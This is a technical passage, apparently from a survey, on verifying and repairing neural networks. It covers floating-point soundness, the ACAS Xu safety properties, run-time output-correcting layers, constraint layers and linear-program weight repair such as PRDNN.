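A proof usually concerns the network as a function on real numbers, but a computer runs it with floating-point numbers and rounds after each operation. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) therefore distinguish two kinds of soundness in *No Soundness in the Real World*. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the exact function, and practically sound if they hold for the deployed network's outputs.

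The difference between exact and computer arithmetic can be large. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1, but a computer that works from left to right with 32-bit floating-point numbers gets 0, because the format cannot hold 2²⁴ + 1 exactly. Suppose a network computes this sum, s, and adds h · (1 − s) to the score of a wrong option. In exact arithmetic, the added term is always zero, so a verifier can prove that the network is safe. On the computer, the term equals h for every input, and a large enough h gives the wrong option the highest score. Calculating more precisely during verification doesn't help, because the verifier would still be analyzing the exact function rather than the one the computer runs.

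Some verifiers use interval arithmetic, rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the example, this gives a range from 0 to 2 for s, which includes the computer's result. But a verifier that adds the numbers in the order 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gets exactly 1 and misses the problem. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds cover the deployed result if the verifier is given an order of operations that produces the extreme values. In practice, the order may depend on hardware and software, and on parallel processors it can change from one run to the next.

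Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or order of the operations and produce faulty outputs only in a chosen environment. Every verifier the researchers tested gave wrong results on these networks. The attack requires maliciously chosen weights, so it does not show that ordinary training produces such faults. Ordinary rounding errors are much smaller and matter mainly when two scores nearly tie. Still, some counterexamples violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another, which led Kaulen and colleagues to introduce the second scoring rule.

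Rounding can also break an ordering constraint when a strictly increasing function is applied to all the scores, even though the function would preserve their order in exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|). In 32-bit arithmetic, SoftSign maps 15 to 0.9375 and the slightly larger 15.00000286 to 0.93749994. The computer rounds the denominator up in the second case, which outweighs the increase in the numerator. If these inputs were the scores of two advisories, SoftSign would reverse their order.

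One response is to verify the program that runs the network, including its arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code in C with known correct answers. The examples ranged from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11% of the examples, a wrong answer for 3% and no verdict for the other 86%. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Supplying the code for mathematical functions such as the hyperbolic tangent made little difference. The tools improved markedly between 2023 and 2024, after the release of an earlier version of the benchmark, but the newer version has had a more moderate effect so far.

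Changing the arithmetic may be more practical. Szász and colleagues point to fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point. Unless a result is too large for the format, adding them is exact and the order of the additions doesn't matter. A verifier can include the remaining rounding errors in its bounds because their limits are known.

For a network that keeps floating-point numbers, a verifier could in principle prove that y₀ is below y₁ by a certain margin. The error in a 32-bit sum of n numbers is at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸ · n times the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order of the additions. If the proven margin exceeds the total error that can build up across the layers, y₀ is also below y₁ when the computer runs the network. This check would catch the malicious example, because its huge numbers allow an error larger than s. But worst-case errors grow from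 layer to layer, so the required margin may be too large for a deep network.

### From one decision to a whole encounter

ACAS Xu issues a new advisory every second, but each of the ten properties concerns a single output. When property 3 applies, for example, the aircraft are less than a second from meeting, and even a strong turn begun at once moves the ownship only about 22 feet sideways before they meet. Whether they collide depends almost entirely on earlier advisories, which property 3 does not constrain. At longer range, a network could satisfy a "not first" constraint every second and still alternate between left and right turns, keeping the aircraft roughly on course.

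Bak and Tran therefore analysed the closed loop, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's position and the new position determines the next advisory. Their method, backreachability, works backwards from collisions to find the states that could lead to them. To make this manageable, they rounded the state of the encounter to finitely many values. If no chain of states leads from a possible starting point to a collision, the rounded system is safe. When the method found such a chain, they made the rounding finer until they found an encounter in which the original, unrounded system also had a collision.

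They assumed perfect sensors, a pilotless aircraft that follows each advisory instantly and manoeuvres ideally, and an intruder that flies straight. These assumptions would limit the value of a safety proof, but they strengthen a negative result, because sensor errors, a poor response by the aircraft or unexpected moves by the intruder can't explain the collisions. The networks can thus lead to collisions even though many of them satisfy properties 3 and 4.

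Finding that collisions can occur does not show how common they are. In the simulations by Julian and colleagues, near mid-air collisions were about as rare with their networks as with the original table. Both results can be correct, because the simulations averaged over many encounters, while Bak and Tran searched for any encounter that fails.

Other researchers reduce the whole sequence to a property of a single step, which an ordinary verifier can check. They look for a set of safe states from which each step leads to a state in the same set. A system that starts in the set therefore stays in it for any number of steps. The network given to the verifier has to include the controller, the function that defines the set, and a model of how the system moves.

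The 2025 competition had a benchmark of this type, Cersyve, based on control tasks with two to six state variables. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 of its problems, proving the property in six and refuting it in six. It also solved all 80 problems in a related benchmark on the stability of a drone's controller, and the property held in 68 of them. These networks are tiny, with at most about 4,000 parameters. The drone benchmark uses another small network, trained to approximate the drone's physics, so its proofs apply only to that approximation. A similar model for ACAS Xu would also have to cover anything the intruder aircraft might do.

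### What the property leaves open

A proof covers only the requirements that someone specified. Leino and colleagues observe that experts often specify what a classifier must not do and let it learn the right answer from the training data. Property 3, for instance, accepts a turn in either direction, including a turn towards the side where the intruder will pass.

The properties also apply to only small parts of the input space. By volume, property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of the space and property 2 about one part in 5,000, calculated by multiplying the ranges in each precondition. A small region can still be important, since dangerous encounters also occupy a small part of the space. But most inputs to most of the networks are not covered by any of the ten properties.

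A useless network can satisfy these properties. One that gives the same scores for every input, with weak left ranked first and "clear of conflict" second, would make the aircraft fly in a circle every four minutes. It would still satisfy properties 2, 3 and 4 everywhere, and property 1 if its score for "clear of conflict" is high enough. Properties 5 to 10 concern one network each, so this network could replace at least 39 of the 45 without violating any property.

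Adding properties helps only as far as experts can state them. A closed-loop requirement such as "never collide" is closer to the system's purpose, but it does not forbid needless turns either. ACAS Xu is unusual in having a nearly complete specification, because the original table gives the intended scores at every grid point. The networks would fail that specification, since even after the improved training their advice sometimes differed from the table's in the direction or sharpness of a turn. An image classifier has only a finite collection of labelled pictures instead of such a table.

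Changing a network's weights to make it satisfy its constraints can lower its accuracy on inputs that the constraints do not cover, so developers still have to measure accuracy on labelled examples after a repair.

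## Correcting the outputs at run time

An ordering constraint concerns only the order of the scores, so a program can enforce it without changing the network's weights. The program rearranges the output scores if their order violates the constraint. Leino and colleagues implemented such a program as a self-correcting layer attached to the end of existing networks. The layer treats the original network as a black box and uses only the input, the output vector and the list of constraints.

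### How the layer corrects an output

For an input x and an output y = f(x), the layer takes these steps:

1. It evaluates every precondition on x. The constraints whose preconditions hold are active. If y satisfies all their postconditions, the layer returns y unchanged.
2. Otherwise it joins the active postconditions with ∧ and expands the result into a list of alternatives, each of which is a conjunction of comparisons.
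3. It goes through the list twice. On the first pass, it skips every alternative that places the predicted class below some other class. On the second pass, it tries the ones it skipped.
4. It builds the order graph of each alternative it tries and rejects the alternative if the graph has a cycle. It stops at the first alternative without one.
5. It sorts that graph topologically, which gives a full ranking of the classes. The predicted class comes first if the alternative allows it.
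6. It sorts the existing scores and gives the highest to the first class in the ranking, the next highest to the second, and so on.

If every alternative has a cycle, no ordering satisfies the active constraints. The layer then abstains by returning a special symbol instead of scores.

Leino and colleagues work through the earlier example of an accurate but unsafe output. Property 2 is active, and the network returns [100, 900, 300, 140, 500]. Weak left (class 1) ranks first, and clear of conflict (class 0) violates the property by ranking last. The postcondition requires at least one of y₁ < y₀, y₂ < y₀, y₃ < y₀ and y₄ < y₀. The first would push weak left out of first place, so the layer skips it and takes y₂ < y₀, whose graph has the single arrow 0 → 2.

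Several rankings are consistent with this arrow, and Leino and colleagues assume that the sort returns 1, 4, 0, 2, 3. Assigning the sorted scores 900, 500, 300, 140 and 100 to the outputs in that order gives [300, 900, 140, 100, 500]. Clear of conflict now ranks third, and weak left still ranks first.

### Why the choice of alternative matters

The original ranking was 1, 4, 2, 3, 0. The correction moved clear of conflict (class 0) above both weak right (class 2) and strong left (class 3), so it reversed two pairs of classes. Requiring clear of conflict to rank above strong left instead of weak right would have reversed only one pair, because clear of conflict was directly below strong left.

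The paper's appendix gives the sort that the layer actually uses. It lowers each class's score to the smallest score among the classes that must rank above it, sorts by these lowered scores, and breaks ties in favour of the class with fewer arrows on the longest path leading to it. On the example, this sort gives a different result from the one in the text (see the second and third rows of the table). The last column is the sum of the absolute changes in the five scores.

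| Alternative | Output | Ranking | Pairs reversed | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (original output) | [100, 900, 300, 140, 500] | 1, 4, 2, 3, 0 | – | – |
| y₂ < y₀, ranking assumed in the text | [300, 900, 140, 100, 500] | 1, 4, 0, 2, 3 | 2 | 400 |
| y₂ < y₀, sort from the appendix | [140, 900, 100, 300, 500] | 1, 4, 3, 0, 2 | 2 | 400 |
| y₃ < y₀, sort from the appendix | [140, 900, 300, 100, 500] | 1, 4, 2, 0, 3 | 1 | 80 |
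| y₄ < y₀, sort from the appendix | [140, 900, 500, 300, 100] | 1, 2, 3, 0, 4 | 3 | 800 |

All four corrections are safe and keep weak left in first place, but the fourth drops strong right from second place to last. ACAS Xu adds up weighted scores over several possible states, so such changes can affect the advisory the aircraft receives.

Within each pass, the layer takes the first alternative that works, so the result depends on the order of the alternatives in the property. Listing y₃ < y₀ first would give the smallest correction here without changing the property's meaning. A program could also try every alternative and keep the one that reverses the fewest pairs, which takes little computation when there are only four. Leino and colleagues suggest that the order could be learned.

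Property 3 is an example where the prediction has to change. Suppose it is active and the network returns [900, 100, 300, 140, 500], with clear of conflict first and strong right second. Every alternative places clear of conflict below some turn, so the first pass finds nothing, and the second pass selects y₀ < y₁. The sort then gives clear of conflict the lowest score, which was weak left's. The corrected output is [100, 140, 500, 300, 900], with strong right first. The other three alternatives would also have put strong right first, because the sort keeps the turns in the same order. For this property, the new advisory is therefore always the network's second choice.

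The sort can also discard the network's ordering of some classes. For example, the CIFAR-100 rule requires all five members of the predicted superclass to rank above the other 95 classes. If the network predicts oak and ranks the lowest of the five trees 41st, 36 classes from other superclasses rank above that tree. The sort lowers all 36 to that tree's score, and each has a longest incoming path of one arrow. They are therefore tied on both criteria, and the published algorithm has no further rule for ordering them.

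### What the theorems guarantee

Leino and colleagues prove that the corrected output satisfies the active constraints whenever some output vector can, and that the layer abstains only when none can. The proof holds for any network and any weights. It works because the constraints depend only on the order of the scores, so the existing scores can always be rearranged to satisfy an alternative that has no cycle.

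Abstention may affect very few inputs. If one constraint requires y₀ < y₁ for x ≤ 0.5 and another requires y₁ < y₀ for x ≥ 0.5, the layer abstains only at x = 0.5. An aircraft would still need a fallback for that input, since its collision-avoidance system cannot simply stop.

A second theorem shows that the corrected output keeps the network's predicted class first if any allowed ordering does, a property the paper calls transparency. The two passes and the sort ensure this by making the layer try every alternative in which no arrow points to the predicted class before it tries the rest.

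The accuracy guarantee holds if accuracy is consistent with safety, meaning that at every input some allowed output ranks the correct class first. When the original prediction is correct, some allowed ordering keeps it first, so by transparency the layer also keeps it first and never makes a correct prediction wrong. The layer can occasionally correct a wrong prediction, when the constraints rule it out and the class that replaces it is correct.

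The argument applies to each input separately, so a conflict between safety and accuracy at some inputs does not affect the others. Where the two conflict, the layer enforces safety over accuracy. Property 8, for example, allows only clear of conflict or weak left as the top-ranked advisory. If the correct advisory for an input covered by this property were a strong turn and the network returned it, the layer would have to replace it.

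Transparency preserves only the top-ranked class. Suppose a CIFAR-100 network wrongly predicts oak and ranks the correct class, which is not a tree, second. The correction moves the other four tree classes above the correct class, which falls to sixth or lower. Top-one accuracy stays the same, but the correction lowers top-five accuracy, the share of inputs whose correct class is among the five highest-ranked.

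The layer also avoids the rounding problem that undermines proofs about exact arithmetic, because it compares and rearranges the floating-point scores the computer produced, and neither operation involves rounding. The scores must be different, because reordering two equal scores cannot put one strictly above the other. Leino and colleagues suggest breaking ties by slightly perturbing the output.

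### What the correction costs

For m classes and α constraints, where constraint i has pᵢ alternatives, the worst-case running time is

O(log m · p₁p₂…p_α + m log m).

The product is the largest possible number of combined alternatives, each of which needs a cycle test. The second term is the time needed for sorting. Neither term depends on the size of the network. If 20 constraints with four alternatives each were active at the same input, the product would be 4²⁰, or about 10¹². Some growth of this kind is unavoidable in general, because deciding whether arbitrary ordering constraints can be satisfied is NP-complete.

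The formula counts each operation on a whole matrix as a single step, which suits a graphics processor. The layer stores the order graph as an m × m matrix and computes the longest path between every pair of classes by repeatedly combining the matrix with itself. A path of non-zero length from a class back to itself means the graph has a cycle. For 100 classes, this takes seven rounds of about a million additions and comparisons each.

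In experiments with randomly generated constraints, only the number of classes noticeably increased the running time. Adding constraints or alternatives made little difference because the layer stops as soon as it finds an alternative that works. But these experiments avoided the hard cases. Leino and colleagues discarded every random alternative that contained a cycle, and any two preconditions overlapped only about 30% of the time, so the layer would have found a workable alternative quickly. Developers of a real-time system need an upper limit on the running time, which they would have to derive from their own constraints. If the specification is fixed, they could work out in advance which preconditions overlap and store a suitable alternative for each combination.

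### Experiments

Leino and colleagues compared their layer with ART, a method that retrains a network to satisfy its constraints. The first test used the nine ACAS Xu properties that are ordering constraints. The second used 500 local robustness constraints, each for a box around a different input, on a network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide.

| Test | Measure | Original | ART | Self-correcting |
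|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 36 violating networks | networks made safe | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| | accuracy | 100% | 94.4% | 100% |
| ACAS Xu, 9 compliant networks | networks safe | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| | accuracy | 100% | 94.3% | 100% |
| Collision detection | constraints guaranteed, of 500 | 328 | 481 | 500 |
| | accuracy | 99.9% | 96.8% | 99.9% |

For ACAS Xu, "accuracy" means agreement with the original networks. The original training data are not public, so the test used 5,000 random inputs per network, labelled by the original network, which scores 100% by construction. ART's networks changed the advisory for nearly 6% of the inputs. Some of those changes could have been improvements, since the original networks do not always match the table. But ART changed the nine compliant networks just as much, so most of the changes seem to come from retraining rather than from the need for safety.

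The test inputs also provide little evidence about the correction, because they hardly ever trigger it. A random sample of 5,000 contains about one input to which property 2 applies, and the region where property 3 applies is thousands of times smaller. Leino and colleagues report that no test input violated a constraint in a way that required a different advisory, although such inputs exist.

For most of the known faults, the theorem is better evidence than the test. Of the 36 violations that Katz and colleagues found, 35 were of property 2, which requires that clear of conflict not rank last. When it does rank last, moving it above an advisory other than the first-ranked one always satisfies the property, so the correction never changes which advisory ranks first. For these 35 violations, the correction therefore matters only if the system uses the lower-ranked scores. ACAS Xu does use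 them, but it averages over several states, and clear of conflict can still have the lowest total even if it isn't last in any single state.

In the collision test, the layer's perfect score follows from the theorem because the 500 constraints never contradict each other. The layer checks whether the input lies in one of the 500 boxes and, if so, enforces the class that the network assigns to that box's centre. This makes the network robust around those 500 inputs and doesn't change its outputs elsewhere. A user would have to add a constraint for each new input that needs robustness around it.

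The layer had many more violations to correct on CIFAR-100. Leino and colleagues used both a small image classifier, with about a million parameters, and ResNet-50, a standard design with about 24 million. One of the networks violated the superclass rule on about 98% of its inputs, and the layer removed every violation without changing accuracy.

| Network | Added time per input | Increase in prediction time |
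|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 0.26 ms | less than 8× |
| Collision detection | about 0.5 ms | less than 3× |
| CIFAR-100, small network | 0.77 ms | about 12× |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.82 ms | about 6× |

The delay depends mainly on the number of classes, so it matters relatively less as the network grows. ACAS Xu needs one advisory per second, and even many evaluations per advisory would leave ample time. However, the reported delays are averages on a desktop graphics processor, and aircraft hardware is much less powerful.

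### Objections to correcting outputs

The layer leaves the weights unchanged, so the network still violates its constraints when it is verified or used without the layer. The layer corrects outputs only for inputs that satisfy a property's precondition. Property 3 stops applying at 1,800 feet, so if the network advises no action at both 1,799 and 1,801 feet, the layer changes only the advice at 1,799 feet. The corrected network's advice may therefore change abruptly at the edge of the region.

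The layer's guarantee does not depend on the network's weights, so developers can retrain or replace the network and keep the same layer. Leino and colleagues also tried training a network with the layer attached, which is possible because the layer passes gradients back to the network. Their simple attempt showed no clear benefit over adding the layer after training.

A more serious objection is that the substituted ranking may be arbitrary, because the constraint rules out some orderings but gives no reason to prefer any of the others. The layer's bias toward the original order makes sense if the network was nearly right, but less so if the network gave an answer that experts consider dangerous, since its second-ranked output may reflect the same mistake.

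A developer who knows the right answer can substitute it for the network's wrong output. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes such a system for simplified versions of ACAS X. A program compares the network with the original table and stores every entry that the network gets wrong. During flight, the system looks for the current input among the stored entries and runs the network only if the input isn't there. In the best designs, the network was right for at least 97% of the table's entries. For the horizontal version, which has fixed aircraft speeds, replacing the table with the network and the stored entries reduced the system's size by a factor of almost 1,000.

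At the table's grid points, this guarantee is stronger than an ordering constraint, but it doesn't cover the inputs between those points. An earlier version covered them by using verifiers to check 304,000 boxes of inputs, though only for one value of τ and one pair of speeds. Both versions require a complete table of correct answers. An ordering constraint is most useful where experts can rule out some answers but can't supply the right one.

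The layer also has to check whether the input meets each precondition. That is easy for "the intruder is less than 1,800 feet away", but checking "the photograph shows a pedestrian" would require a second classifier with errors of its own. Even an easy precondition is checked against the measured input, so a faulty distance reading can leave a constraint inactive when it should apply. The layer also cannot enforce relational properties, because it processes only one output at a time.

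### Layers that build constraints into the network

Permuting scores cannot always enforce a value bound or a margin. Other output layers compute new values, and most of them form part of the network during training. Brosowsky, Keck and colleagues, in *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks*, confine the output to a polytope, which is a bounded region cut out by linear inequalities. Their design, ConstraintNet, uses the fact that every point of a polytope is a weighted average of its corners. If the corners are v₁, …, v_M, the network computes M numbers z₁, …, z_M, and the last layer returns

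y = σ₁(z)·v₁ + … + σ_M(z)·v_M,

where σ is the softmax function. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so y always lies inside the polytope, whatever the network computes. The corners can differ from one input to the next, and the network receives a description of them as an extra input so that it can adapt its answer. In one experiment, the network locates the eyes and nose in a photograph of a face, and the constraint keeps all three inside a box and the eyes above the nose.

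The usual alternative is projection, which replaces a forbidden output with the nearest allowed one. Brosowsky and colleagues point out that projection puts every corrected output on the boundary of the allowed region and requires solving an optimisation problem each time. Their layer avoids both problems, but its outputs can never reach the boundary because softmax weights are never zero. This is an advantage for ordering constraints, where outputs on the boundary are ties.

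Listing the corners is practical only for small problems. If scores must lie between 0 and 1, the polytope for "clear of conflict is first" has 17 corners. In one, all five scores are 0. In the other 16, clear of conflict scores 1 and each turn scores 0 or 1. For the CIFAR-100 rule, a single superclass gives more than 2⁹⁵ corners. Without limits on the scores, a simpler formula works. Brosowsky and colleagues keep a value above a threshold b by computing exp(z) + b. Similarly, setting y₀ = z₀ and yⱼ = z₀ − exp(zⱼ) for every turn j keeps clear of conflict first.

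A polytope is convex, so a single one cannot represent the requirement that an output not rank first. Brosowsky and colleagues suggest computing one answer inside each of several polytopes and training the network to choose among them. Property 3 would need four polytopes, one for each turn that could rank above "clear of conflict".

Abrupt changes at the edge of a precondition are the problem that Mell, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications*, address. With one constraint, they train a predictor G₁ whose outputs always satisfy it and an unrestricted predictor G₀, and return the blend

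F(x) = ς(x)·G₀(x) + (1 − ς(x))·G₁(x).

The function ς measures how far x is from the region where the constraint applies. It is 0 inside the region, so only G₁ contributes to the output there, and it rises smoothly towards 1 further away. If regions overlap, the method needs a predictor for each combination of active constraints, up to 2ᶜ for c constraints. Inside a region, every predictor with a non-zero weight satisfies that region's constraint, so their weighted average does too, provided the set of allowed outputs is convex.

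The aircraft example in the same paper, a vertical collision-avoidance system with nine advisories, did not meet this condition. The safety requirement forbids ranking an advisory first if following it could lead to a state in which no later advisory prevents a collision. Mell and colleagues replaced "not first" with the stricter "always last", which is convex. For a given advisory, this allows one-ninth of the possible rankings instead of eight-ninths.

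| Previous advisory | Network | Accuracy | Unsafe advisories |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear of conflict | ordinary | 96.87% | 0.22% |
| | blended | 96.69% | 0 |
| climb at 1,500 ft/min | ordinary | 93.89% | 0.20% |
| | blended | 94.78% | 0 |

The stricter rule thus barely reduced accuracy, although accuracy does not measure changes in the order below first place. The rule also has a benefit that the paper does not mention. An advisory that is last in every state the system considers possible is also last in the weighted total. The main drawback was that the network grew from 270 neurons to 2,880 to hold 30 predictors.

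### Constraints between classes

Some classifiers can assign several classes to one input, each with its own score between 0 and 1. If one class is part of another, its score should not be higher. For instance, a scan that shows the stomach also shows part of the gastrointestinal system, so "stomach" should not score higher than "gastrointestinal system". *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2021) enforces such hierarchies by raising the score of each class to the highest score among its subclasses. The two scores may then be equal, which the requirement allows.

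They found that the training objective has to take the layer into account. Suppose a scan shows the gastrointestinal system but not the stomach, and the network scores the gastrointestinal system 0.1 and the stomach 0.3. The layer raises the gastrointestinal score to 0.3. An ordinary training step would then increase the stomach score, which is already too high, and leave the network's original gastrointestinal score unchanged, because the stomach score now determines both outputs. The modified objective ignores an absent subclass's score when evaluating the parent class, so training lowers the stomach score and raises the gastrointestinal one.

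Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz also extended the method to rules with "not", such as "if an image shows the abdomen but not its upper or middle part, it shows the lower part". If the rules do not use "not" circularly, the layer finds the smallest set of classes to add, in time proportional to the number of rules. These rules determine which classes the network assigns, so they do not constrain the full ranking.

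### Layers for arbitrary linear constraints

Recent methods handle general linear constraints, which include ordering constraints if each strict comparison requires a small gap ε. *HardNet* (2024) gives a direct formula for enforcing several linear inequalities that vary with the input, so the layer does not need to solve an optimisation problem. *CAffNet* (2026) does the same for any number of inequalities. Both formulas require all the inequalities to hold at once, so they suit "clear of conflict is first" but not "clear of conflict is not first", which requires only one other output to rank higher.

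*Beyond the convexity assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) introduces the Disjunctive Refinement Layer, which enforces rules that use any combination of "and", "or" and "not". The layer is designed for programs that generate artificial tables of data, such as patient records in which the maximum haemoglobin level must not be below the minimum. In 13 of the 25 cases tested, more than half of the rows generated without the layer broke the rules, and adding the layer eliminated all violations.

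The layer processes the outputs one at a time in a fixed order. It keeps each value if the remaining outputs can still be chosen to satisfy the constraints, and otherwise moves it to the nearest value that allows this. To determine which values are allowed, the layer first eliminates the later outputs from the constraints, leaving constraints on the earlier outputs alone. The number of derived constraints can grow faster than any polynomial.

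In the earlier ACAS Xu example, the corrected output depends heavily on the order of processing. If the layer handles clear of conflict last, it raises that score from 100 to just above 140 and leaves the four turns unchanged. If it handles strong right last, only strong right changes, dropping from 500 to just below 100. Handling weak left last would move the predicted advisory from first place to last. Unlike the self-correcting layer, this layer does not guarantee that it will keep the prediction whenever the constraints allow it.

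*DisjunctiveNet* (Pal and Li, 2026) adjusts all the outputs together and minimises the total absolute change. When a property can be satisfied in several alternative ways, a linear program can find the nearest allowed output for each alternative. The method combines these programs into one that assigns weights to the alternatives and minimises the weighted average of the distances. The minimum puts all the weight on the nearest alternative. For example, if the output must lie between 0 and 3 or between 7 and 10, a prediction of 4.5 is 1.5 from the first range and 2.5 from the second, so the program returns 3.

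A prediction of 5 is equally far from the two ranges. An equal mixture of 3 and 7 has the same average distance from 5 as either value alone, but the mixture equals 5, which the constraint forbids. Pal and Li therefore require a solver, such as the simplex algorithm, that returns a corner of the program's solution region, where no such mixing occurs.

On the ACAS Xu output, the smallest total change is just over 40, half that of the best permutation. But the smallest change does not always preserve the prediction. For example, if the scores are (10, 9.9, 5, 0) and the constraint is y₀ < y₁ ∨ y₂ < y₃, the nearest allowed output reverses the ranking of the first two scores. The total change is just over 0.1, but the predicted class changes. The self-correcting layer would swap the last two scores and keep the prediction.

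Solving a linear program also takes longer. On a task with three outputs, Pal and Li measured about 29 milliseconds per input, compared with less than a microsecond for the network alone. The program can grow exponentially with the number of active rules. A faster version treats each rule separately and took 25 milliseconds, but it does not guarantee that the output satisfies all the rules.

The two methods also differ in how they handle contradictory constraints. Pal and Li applied theirs to cell classification, using rules that require a high probability for certain cell types when certain genes are highly active. When these rules conflict for a particular cell, the layer returns the network's output unchanged. This suits a task with unreliable rules, but a safety system would need a signal that the constraints could not be satisfied, which the self-correcting layer provides by abstaining.

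The rules made the cell classifier more accurate when there were few training examples. When there were many, the unconstrained network was the most accurate, but it broke the rules far more often.

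## Repairing weights with linear programs

Unlike a correction at run time, provable repair changes the network itself and guarantees that the new network satisfies the property. Because even a useless network can satisfy many properties, the definition also asks for a small change. Let θ be the list of the network's weights and biases, and θ′ the list after the repair. As Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) define it in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, a minimal repair solves the problem

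minimise |θ′ − θ| subject to: for every x that satisfies P, the new output f′(x) satisfies Q.

The user chooses how to measure the size of the change, commonly as the sum of the absolute changes or the largest single change. A linear program can minimise either. P lists finitely many inputs in point repair and describes continuous regions in region repair.

The problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks, even if only one layer may change. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that an earlier exact method, which relied on a verifier, took days to repair an ACAS Xu network on only three inputs. Faster methods restrict the problem so that it becomes a linear program.

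### Why one layer at a time

Suppose only one layer may change, and an input x reaches that layer as a list of numbers v. The layer then computes (W + Δ)v + b, where Δ holds the changes to the weights. This expression is linear in Δ because v is fixed. If every later ReLU keeps its state, the rest of the network is linear too, so the scores are

f′(x) = f(x) + JΔ,

where Δ is now written as a single column and J holds the derivative of each score with respect to each weight. Requiring yⱼ < yᵢ with a small gap γ becomes

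(Jᵢ − Jⱼ)Δ ≥ fⱼ(x) − fᵢ(x) + γ,

which is a linear inequality in the unknown changes. A conjunction of comparisons gives one inequality per comparison. For the CIFAR-100 superclass rule, each image would contribute 475 of them, once someone has chosen its superclass.

The argument fails if two layers change at once, because the changes then multiply each other. It also fails if a change switches a ReLU on or off. The last layer has no ReLU after it, so repairing it is always a linear program.

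### A last-layer repair by hand

Suppose the last hidden layer turns an input into the features (1, 2), and the output layer has the weight rows (1, 1) and (2, 0) and no biases. The scores are 1 + 2 = 3 and 2 + 0 = 2. The repair must make the second class lead by 0.1. If the changes to the two rows are (a, b) and (c, d), the requirement is

c + 2d − a − 2b ≥ 1.1.

The smallest total change alters only one weight, which multiplies the larger feature. Adding 0.55 to the second row's second weight gives the scores 3 and 3.1. Subtracting 0.55 from the weight above it would be an equally small repair. The smallest maximum change uses all four weights. The absolute values of the coefficients add up to 6, so each weight moves by 1.1/6, or about 0.183. The first row's weights fall, the second row's rise, and the scores become 2.45 and 2.55.

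Both repairs also change the predicted class at the features (1, 1.2), where neither was meant to change it. The original scores there are 2.2 and 2, so the first class wins. The first repair changes the scores to 2.2 and 2.66, and the second to about 1.80 and 2.40, so the second class wins in both cases. The first class originally won whenever the second feature exceeded the first, but after either repair it wins only when the second feature is more than twice as large as the first.

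A developer can preserve the prediction at an input by adding a constraint for that input to the linear program. Requiring the first class to lead by 0.1 at (1, 1.2) raises the smallest total change from 0.55 to 2.65, and it changes the prediction at (1, 0.5) from the second class to the first. When the first feature is 1, the difference between the scores is a linear function of the second feature, so its sign can change only once. If the second class wins at (1, 2) and the first wins at (1, 1.2), the first must also win at (1, 0.5). No edit to the last layer, with or without biases, can avoid this.

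A small change in the weights is only a rough substitute for a small change in behaviour. Fu and Li (2021) make this objection in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, pointing out that changing one weight can affect the outputs for inputs far from the faulty one.

### Decoupled networks

Changes to earlier layers can switch ReLUs on or off. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method, PRDNN, prevents this by running two copies of the network. The activation channel keeps the original weights and determines which ReLUs are on. The value channel computes the scores, but each of its ReLUs copies the on/off state of the matching ReLU in the activation channel. A repair edits one layer of the value channel, so the ReLU states stay fixed and the scores are exactly linear in the edit.

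A slightly simplified version of one of their examples has one input and the output −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), which is −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. The repair must bring the output at x = 0.5 between −1 and −0.8, and the output at x = 1.5 between −0.2 and 0. The smallest total change to the hidden layer's weights raises the first neuron's weight from 1 to 1.6 and the second's from 1 to about 2.13. In an ordinary network, the second neuron would then become active at x ≈ 0.47 instead of x = 1, and the output at x = 0.5 would be about −0.73, outside the required range. In the decoupled network, the second neuron still contributes only above x = 1, so the outputs are exactly −0.8 and −0.2.

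The repair makes the function jump at x = 1, from about −1.6 just below to about −0.47 just above. Fu and Li count this loss of continuity as a defect of the method. Majd, Clark and colleagues rule the method out for controlling robots for the same reason in *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023).

For a given layer of the decoupled network, the linear program either finds the smallest repair or proves that none exists. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested this on SqueezeNet, an image classifier with about 728,000 parameters, which they reduced to nine classes. The repair set contained up to 752 photographs that such classifiers often get wrong, and SqueezeNet classified only 18.6% of them correctly. With all 752, PRDNN found a repair in seven of the ten layers it tried, proved that two had none, and timed out on the last. The best repair took eight and a half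 minutes and lowered accuracy on about 500 ordinary images by 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on the repair set alone, also corrected all 752 but lowered that accuracy by 13 to 15 points. PRDNN's figure is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the best layer using the same images on which they measured the loss.

### From regions to corners

The activation channel also fixes the boundaries of the linear regions, which makes region repair possible. Within a linear region, the output at any point is a weighted average of the outputs at the region's corners. The outputs that satisfy a conjunction of comparisons form a convex set, so if the conjunction holds at every corner, it holds throughout the region. PRDNN therefore divides the precondition's region into linear regions, lists their corners and repairs the network at those points. A corner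 shared by two linear regions is listed twice, once for each region, because the repaired function may approach a different value from each side.

The method depends on listing the linear regions, which Sotoudeh and Thakur could do only along lines and on flat two-dimensional slices. In one test, each line ran from a clean image of a handwritten digit to the same image with artificial fog added, and the repaired network had to classify every blend along the line as that digit. A hundred such lines gave 16,024 corners. Repairing the middle layer of a three-layer network took 11 minutes, lowered accuracy on clean digits by 2.4 points and raised it on foggy digits in general by 43 points. Fine-tuning was very sensitive to its settings. One configuration lowered accuracy on clean digits by 31 points. Another lowered it by 3.2 points, raised accuracy on foggy digits by 60 points and finished in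 under two seconds, but gave no guarantee for the blends between its sampled images.

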